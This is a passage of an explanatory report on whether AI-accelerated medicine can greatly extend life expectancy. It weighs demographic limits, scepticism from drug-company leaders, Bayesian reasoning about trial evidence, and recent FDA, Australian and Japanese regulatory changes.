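The full life tables show a gain of almost 4 years from curing heart disease, so the rule is fairly accurate. Curing both diseases adds more than the sum of the separate gains, because fewer of the people saved from one then die of the other.

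By the same rule, the panel's rapid forecast of 16 extra years is equivalent to cutting death rates at every age by three-quarters. Raising life expectancy from 79 to 150 this way would require a 99.8% cut. The 95% fall in cancer deaths that Amodei projects would add less than three years, so his forecast of a doubled lifespan depends almost entirely on slowing aging.

These calculations assume that causes of death are independent, as *The decline of ‘Deaths of Despair’ in Italy* explains. But a smoker saved from lung cancer has a higher than average risk of heart disease, so the gain from curing cancer may be somewhat smaller than calculated. Life expectancy also leaves out the years of illness that a cure would prevent.

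### The case against radical life extension

In the 2024 *Nature Aging* paper "Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century", the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues defined radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy of 0.3 years per calendar year, or three years per decade. The panel's rapid forecast is lower, at about two years per decade.

*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity advocacy site Lifespan.io, summarises a study by Olshansky's team. The study used data from 1990 to 2019 for the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries with very high life expectancy. Gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly since 1990. At current death rates, on average 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys would reach 100. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys would.

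The team calculated how much death rates would have to fall to add one year to life expectancy. For men, going from 82 to 83 requires a fall of 9.5%, close to the 8% that the doubling rule gives. For women, going from 88 to 89 requires a fall of 20.3%, which is surprisingly high by the same rule. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most major causes of death.

Another team reached a similar conclusion by following people born in the same year instead of using one year's death rates. The Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025) reports that all six forecasting methods showed slower gains for people born between 1939 and 2000, and that no group born in those years is expected to live to 100 on average. One of the researchers explains in the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research reveals longevity gains slowing,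 life expectancy of 100 unlikely* that much of the earlier rise came from saving infants and children. Few children now die in rich countries, so medicine cannot repeat that gain there.

Critics accept most of these figures but object to the word "implausible". Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who has long argued that medicine can defeat aging, told Lifespan.io that the paper shows only that large gains require breakthroughs against aging, and gives no reason to think such breakthroughs implausible. Olshansky's team wrote that its limits "are not brick walls", and Olshansky has campaigned for research to slow aging since the 2000s.

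The critics are right that past death rates can't rule out a kind of treatment that nobody has yet received. If a drug lengthened human life by 25%, about as much as rapamycin does in mice, American life expectancy would rise from 79 to almost 99. But that is no reason to expect such a drug by a particular date, and the monkey studies suggest that results in mice may not carry over to primates.

### What people who develop medicines expect

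Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis, rejected the forecast of cures within five to ten years in a *Financial Times* interview in November 2026. *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* (赵, 2026) reports that he expects AI to cut the average development time for a drug from 12 years to 8 within the next decade. He also hopes that the success rate of drugs entering human trials will rise from 8% to 12%, which would yield 50% more approvals from the same number of candidates.

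Narasimhan's company has found that AI can already save up to two of the four years spent on discovery. His forecast therefore leaves only about two more years to be saved in the rest of development. He expects so little mainly because his company estimates that scientists understand only about 5% of how the human body works, far less than they understand about computer code. The estimate is rough, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. He thinks animal and human trials will remain necessary, though regulators might relax their requirements if companies could reliably predict how a drug will behave in people.

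Narasimhan has interests on both sides. Novartis works with Isomorphic Labs, and he joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, according to 自由時報's *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀！諾華執行長：新藥研發有望從12年縮短至8年* (2026). His doubts about Amodei's timetable are more persuasive because they go against the interests of a company he helps oversee. Amodei made his November prediction as part of a pitch to investors, and Anthropic is starting its own drug programmes. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* (2026) describes cures as part of Anthropic's plan to make a profit.

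Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex, called the predictions "complete BS". Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that Vertex had assessed about 50 AI firms, none of which had produced a viable drug on its own. This is useful evidence about those firms' tools, but weaker evidence about the much more capable systems Amodei has in mind.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, argued in a March 2026 essay that the complexity of biology, poor data and badly designed incentives are bigger obstacles to curing cancer than a lack of intelligence (summarised in the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*). She cites tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was hard to make and had little time left on its patent, so further investment made little financial sense. A more capable AI model might have found an easier way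 to make the drug, but could not have extended the patent. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and her argument weakens one of the main reasons for building it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, largely agrees with her but thinks she underrates the need for better algorithms. He quotes David Ricks, chief executive of Eli Lilly, in *F Cancer*, complaining that today's models learn human language and not the language of chemistry and biology. That objection is somewhat weaker now that Claude can run specialised protein-design programs.

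### Biologists who expect much longer lives

Some scientists expect far more than the panel does. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) argued that a modest success against aging could lead to much faster progress, and in 2021 he gave a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity by 2036, which is close to Amodei's timetable. De Grey heads a foundation that raises money for rejuvenation research, so he has an incentive to be optimistic, though he held these views long before he set it up.

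*No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) argues that doctors now treat diseases of old age one at a time, which lets patients live longer with illness. In animals, slowing aging postpones many of those diseases together and raises the maximum lifespan, but nobody has yet properly tried it in people. If slowing aging had the same effects in humans, the small gains from curing single diseases would be a poor guide to what medicine could achieve.

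Steven Austad, whose team reviewed the mouse trials described earlier, bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would reach 150. Austad still holds that view despite Olshansky's paper. But both men agreed that Austad can win only if researchers find a way to slow aging, probably by the middle of the century. So even Austad, an optimist, allows researchers about fifteen years more than Amodei does.

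## How much evidence to require before approval

Regulators could bring some of these dates forward by requiring less evidence, but they would then approve more drugs that don't work or do more harm than good (type I errors, or false positives). In exchange, they would reject or delay fewer drugs that work (type II errors, or false negatives).

Harm from a bad drug is easier to see than harm from delay. People who had heart attacks while taking Vioxx could sue Merck, but nobody can name the people who would have lived if statins had arrived a year earlier. Officials therefore have reason to fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one, even when the delay would cause more deaths.

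### What a positive trial proves

How far to trust a positive trial depends on how likely the drug was to work beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. Bayes' rule gives

chance that the drug works = (prior × power) ÷ (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate).

Suppose a trial has 90% power and a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and companies test 1,000 drugs that each have a 10% prior chance of working. About 100 of the drugs work, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 that don't work, about 22 pass by luck. A drug that passes therefore has an 80% chance of working. If the prior had been 80%, 720 drugs that work and 5 that don't would pass, so a drug that passed would have a better than 99% chance of working.

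A positive result multiplies the odds that a drug works by 0.9 ÷ 0.025 = 36. A 10% prior is odds of 1 to 9, which one positive trial raises to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second positive trial raises the odds to 144 to 1. A drug with an 80% prior therefore starts with the same odds that a drug with a 10% prior reaches after one positive trial.

A regulator could account for that head start by allowing a smaller trial. The table shows the trial size needed, at 90% power, for every drug that passes its trial to have the same 97% chance of working.

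| Prior | False-positive rate allowed | Size compared with the usual trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 56% larger |
| 50% | 2.5% | the same |
| 80% | 10% | 37% smaller |
| 90% | 22.5% | 61% smaller |

For the drug in the earlier example that cuts events by a quarter, an 80% prior probability that it works would reduce the events needed from 508 to about 318. The trial of 10,000 people would then take less than four years instead of nearly six. But the shorter trial would also reveal fewer side effects, and the reasons for expecting the drug to work would not show that it is safe.

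### How a drug could earn a strong prior

A company can't simply declare that its drug has an 80% chance. Past results offer a starting point. If 55% of drugs pass phase 3, as Chancellor found, and the trials have the error rates above, about 60% of the drugs that enter must work. For osteoporosis drugs, with their unusually reliable rat test, the same calculation gives about 93%. (Both figures are rough, because companies also stop trials for commercial reasons.)

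An AI system could earn a strong prior for its drugs in the same way. If a developer recorded before the trials that it expected 20 drugs to work, and 16 did, the success rate would be 80%. But with so few drugs, the true rate could be from 56% to 94%, and 56% is no better than average. The record would also have to come from similar drugs. Pelacarsen failed even though human genetics had given it a good prior.

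Regulators have used priors before. For the haemophilia drug Xyntha, the FDA accepted a prior based on safety data from an earlier version of the product. A slide in UCSF's *American Course on Drug Development* lists possible sources for a prior, including foreign trials, a company's own earlier studies, and adult data for a trial in children. If a prior looks too strong, the regulator can discount it, demand a clearer result, or ask for more patients.

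In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on such Bayesian methods for drug trials. It had published guidance for medical devices in 2010 but had not done so for drugs, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). The agency describes the prior as information from before the study, not as a subjective belief. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, supports that description and points out that conventional trials already use prior information to choose their sample size.

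The change may be smaller than it sounds. Another post on the blog, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), criticizes the guidance because its first design method is to calibrate the trial to the usual false-positive rate. If the FDA insists on that rate, 2.5%, regardless of the prior, a company with a very promising drug can't use the smaller trials in the table.

### Setting the standard by the severity of the disease

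The right threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) looked for the trial design that minimizes expected harm. Their model counts the side effects of ineffective drugs, the illness that continues when a regulator rejects an effective drug, and the delay that each extra trial patient adds. They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1 using US data on death and disability, gave side effects a score of 0.07, and assumed that every drug has a 50% chance of being effective before it is tested.

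| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Conventional trial with 90% power | – | 2.5% | 1,345 |

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimate that the optimal limit on the chance of an ineffective drug passing its trial is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual limit of 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

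This is a good argument against a single threshold but a weaker one for faster trials. For 22 of the 25 diseases in the 2015 version, the model's best trial is larger than the conventional one, because rejecting an effective drug does so much harm that the optimal power is about 98%.

The result for pancreatic cancer also depends heavily on the 50% prior. Using a 10% prior in the same formula lowers the best false-positive rate from 28% to about 4%. A 50% prior is reasonable for an average drug in phase 3, but optimistic for a disease in which most drugs have failed. The model also leaves out money and the harm to patients who take a useless drug instead of a better one.

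### From thalidomide to HIV

In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress began to require "substantial evidence" that a drug works. A West German company had sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It damaged more than 10,000 children, many of whom were born with severely shortened limbs. The United States largely escaped the disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better safety data and never approved the drug. The new requirement alone wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

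The FDA generally took the law to require two successful randomised trials, according to *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026), a Worst Pills, Best Pills article from the consumer group Public Citizen. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

People with HIV pushed for faster access to new drugs. The FDA had approved zidovudine in March 1987, after a trial in which 19 patients died on placebo and one died on the drug, but patients had few other options. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP blockaded the agency's headquarters. The FDA introduced faster procedures for life-threatening diseases that month and created accelerated approval in 1992.

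Some activists came to worry about the opposite mistake, approving drugs on too little evidence. In 1994, the Concorde trial found no lasting benefit from starting zidovudine early. That year, the Treatment Action Group asked the FDA to require a large trial of a new HIV drug, saquinavir, before approving it, because its members wanted to know which drugs kept people alive.

### What Amodei and others propose

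In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argues that regulators assume drugs often fail and often have serious safety problems. He blames this partly for the seven to eight years that a drug takes to get through the system. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods for several tasks:

- modelling how a drug moves through the body and acts on it
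- predicting toxicity, so that companies need not test several animal species
- choosing doses
- validating biomarkers
- replacing control groups
- developing surrogate endpoints, especially for aging and brain diseases

He also wants more radical forms of accelerated approval, and warns against "excessive skepticism" towards drugs that work very well.

Setting standards early would require few resources and could save years, since bone density spent seven years in the FDA's qualification programme. The complaint that the FDA is too sceptical is less convincing, because its assumption that most candidates fail matches the record. If AI-designed drugs start to succeed more often, their prior probability of success will rise and regulators should require less evidence for them. But lowering the standard in advance would assume the improvement that the trials are supposed to test.

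The FDA has begun to set standards for how much evidence it needs that an AI model is reliable. Under draft guidance from January 2025, a company has to state what question its model answers, how much the decision depends on the model, and what would happen if it were wrong. The more serious a mistake would be, the more evidence the agency wants. In December 2025, the agency qualified its first AI tool for drug trials, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies in a fatty liver disease. That tool has a narrow task that experts can check, unlike a program that predicts whether a drug will work.

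Teslo distinguishes small early trials, which are meant for learning, from large late ones, which are meant for validation. She wants researchers to start the early trials much sooner and would shorten the late ones mainly by using better surrogate endpoints.

Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer, propose a more general rule in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*. The FDA would state what uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve and accept any method that resolves it. They give the example of a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological medicine, which laboratory tests can compare with the original so closely that another trial in patients may add little. But only a trial can show whether an Alzheimer's drug with an untried target helps patients. Epstein and Niazi also want developers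 to test their models against real patient outcomes, not just against other models, and to show reviewers the training data and known failures.

This is probably the most useful proposal because it allows much of what Amodei wants without assuming that AI is right. A regulator could accept a calculated dose today and still reject a biological-age clock as proof that a drug slows aging.

Patient groups often want more flexibility than regulators offer. In 2025, the FDA announced a programme on evidence for rare-disease drugs. Paul Kim, an adviser to the National Organization for Rare Disorders, thought it merely restated existing practice and called it "all wrapper and no gift", according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*.

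Public Citizen defends strict standards but objects just as much to inconsistent ones. Its article criticises the FDA for approving leucovorin for a rare brain condition in March 2026 based on case reports and a literature review, without a clinical trial. In the eight months before, the agency had rejected or refused to review about 20 rare-disease drugs. An unpredictable regulator can approve ineffective drugs and reject effective ones during the same period.

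### One pivotal trial instead of two

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and its head of biological medicines, Vinay Prasad, announced that one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default for new drugs. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), they acknowledge that requiring two trials cuts the chance of approving a useless drug from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. They argue that this protection matters less now that researchers understand how most drugs work and can check their effects on the body. Their best example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it restored normal blood counts, and whose effect later showed up in national death rates.

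Their argument works for drugs that were already likely to be effective before the trial. If a drug had an 80% chance of working, one positive trial leaves less than a 1% chance that it is useless. If it had only a 10% chance of working, one positive trial leaves a 20% chance that it is useless, and a second would reduce that to 0.7%.

The FDA largely accepted this point when it put the policy into draft guidance in June. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) allows an ordinary single trial when there is strong supporting evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Without that support, the single trial has to be highly persuasive. If scientists don't understand the disease or the drug well, the usual 2.5% threshold may not be strict enough.

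The new default of one pivotal trial will probably save more money than time. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million, but companies often run their two trials side by side, so dropping one may not produce a result any sooner. Biogen ran its two aducanumab trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, this way. If it had run only EMERGE, the FDA would have seen an apparently positive trial and a clear fall in amyloid, without the conflicting result from ENGAGE.

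Prasad and Makary expect a "surge in drug development". BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) casts doubt on this, and Prasad and Makary themselves concede that most cancer approvals already rest on single trials. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials were uneasy about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The agency announced it in an opinion article, and Prasad's departure became public a few weeks later.

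### Treatments made for one patient

Some diseases are too rare for any randomised trial. KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with CPS1 deficiency, which stops the liver from clearing ammonia and kills about half of affected babies. A team in Philadelphia designed a base editor, a molecule that changes a single letter of DNA, to correct one of his mutations. They made it and tested it in animals within six months, and the FDA cleared it in about a week. KJ had his first dose in February 2025. He could then eat more protein and needed less medicine, but with only one patient and no control group, researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the editing.

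In November 2025, Prasad and Makary proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway based on this case, and the FDA published draft guidance the following February. According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), a company has to identify the specific defect that causes the disease and design a treatment that acts on it directly. It also has to show that the treatment reached its target or made the intended edit, and compare treated patients against good records of the untreated disease, according to PharmTech's *Impacts of FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework for Ultra-Rare Disease Therapies* (2026).

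McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* stresses that the legal standard for approval hasn't changed. Grouping patients could still save time. According to RAPS's *FDA proposes plausible mechanism pathway*, an FDA official said that one trial could cover several diseases with similar treatments. If the gene editor and its delivery method stay the same and only the target sequence changes, each success gives more reason to expect the treatment to work for the next patient.

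That prior does not apply to every gene-editing treatment. In March 2025, a few weeks after KJ's first dose, a six-year-old Chinese girl known as Mei received a base editor for a mutation in the gene CHD3, which had delayed her development. She died seven days later of a severe immune reaction. Huxiu's *中国6岁女孩接受脑靶向碱基编辑治疗后死亡，凸显基因治疗个体化风险* (2026) contrasts the two cases. KJ's doctors used fat particles to reach the liver, whereas Mei's put a high dose of virus into the fluid around her brain. Waiting was also much more dangerous for KJ, whose disease could soon have killed him.

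*Science* and Retraction Watch made Mei's death public in July 2026, sixteen months after it happened. Families and regulators who judged base editing by published cases in the meantime would have started with too favourable a view of it. A system that approves treatments based on earlier patients' results needs prompt reports of failures as well as successes.

### Faster reviews and faster first trials

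In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, under which it promises a decision within one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. The first approval came that December, for an American-made version of an old antibiotic. Doctors already knew the drug worked, so a quick decision carried little risk. A voucher can save most of a year, but it doesn't shorten the trials, and reviewers rushing to assess an unfamiliar drug could miss a problem.

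The US health department followed in June 2026 with Operation TrialBlazer, a set of measures to speed up clinical trials. The FDA clarified how much manufacturing data companies need before a first human trial, because some had been submitting more than necessary. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says this could save 6 to 12 months, or about 4% to 7% of a typical programme. PharmExec (2026) describes the saving as a policy objective that has not been demonstrated. Another draft guidance describes how to choose a first human dose with FDA-backed computer models instead of animal studies, one of the changes Amodei asked for in the same month.

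On 15 September the FDA launched a pilot that pairs drug companies with research institutions to prepare first human trials faster (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The agency had expected to choose participants in the last quarter of the year, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*. In November its acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, reported significant interest, but it is too early to know whether the pilot saves time.

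Jensen (2026), in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*, reports that the health department is considering a larger change, ending the traditional sequence of trial phases. Its five-year Surpass programme, announced on 30 September, will fund proposals for continuous development instead of separate trials. Three other projects aim to speed up enrolment, build a national data system and give patients a larger role. These changes could shorten recruitment and the idle months between phases, but not the time a slow disease takes to progress.

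### Australia and Japan

American officials worry about losing early trials to Australia and China. Under Australia's notification system, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval. The regulator can inspect or stop a study but doesn't repeat the committee's scientific review. Teslo wants the United States to copy this system for most first trials of conventional drugs, with closer control of risky treatments such as new gene therapies. The FDA normally takes only 30 days to review a first trial, so much of Australia's speed advantage probably comes from requiring less paperwork.

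While Australia's system makes it easier to start testing a drug, Japan's lets companies sell some treatments while they are still collecting evidence. Since 2014, Japan has been able to grant cell and gene therapies temporary approval, for up to seven years, if they are probably effective and appear safe. Patients get these treatments years earlier, through public insurance.

Two of the first three products given conditional approval in Japan have since left the market. Terumo's HeartSheet, a patch of the patient's own muscle cells for severe heart failure, was approved in 2015 after a trial of seven people. In 2024 government advisers concluded that the later data did not show that it worked. The same year, AnGes withdrew Collategene, a gene therapy for blocked leg arteries approved in 2019, because a follow-up study had not reproduced the earlier results. American cancer drugs with accelerated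 approval also have a mixed record, but before approval most of them had at least shrunk tumours in far more than seven patients.

Japan's experience also shows that collecting evidence after approval can take longer than running a trial beforehand. The developers of HeartSheet had to compare treated patients with patients who had not received it, and few patients were suitable for the treatment. Reaching an answer took nine years, and a randomised trial might have given one sooner.
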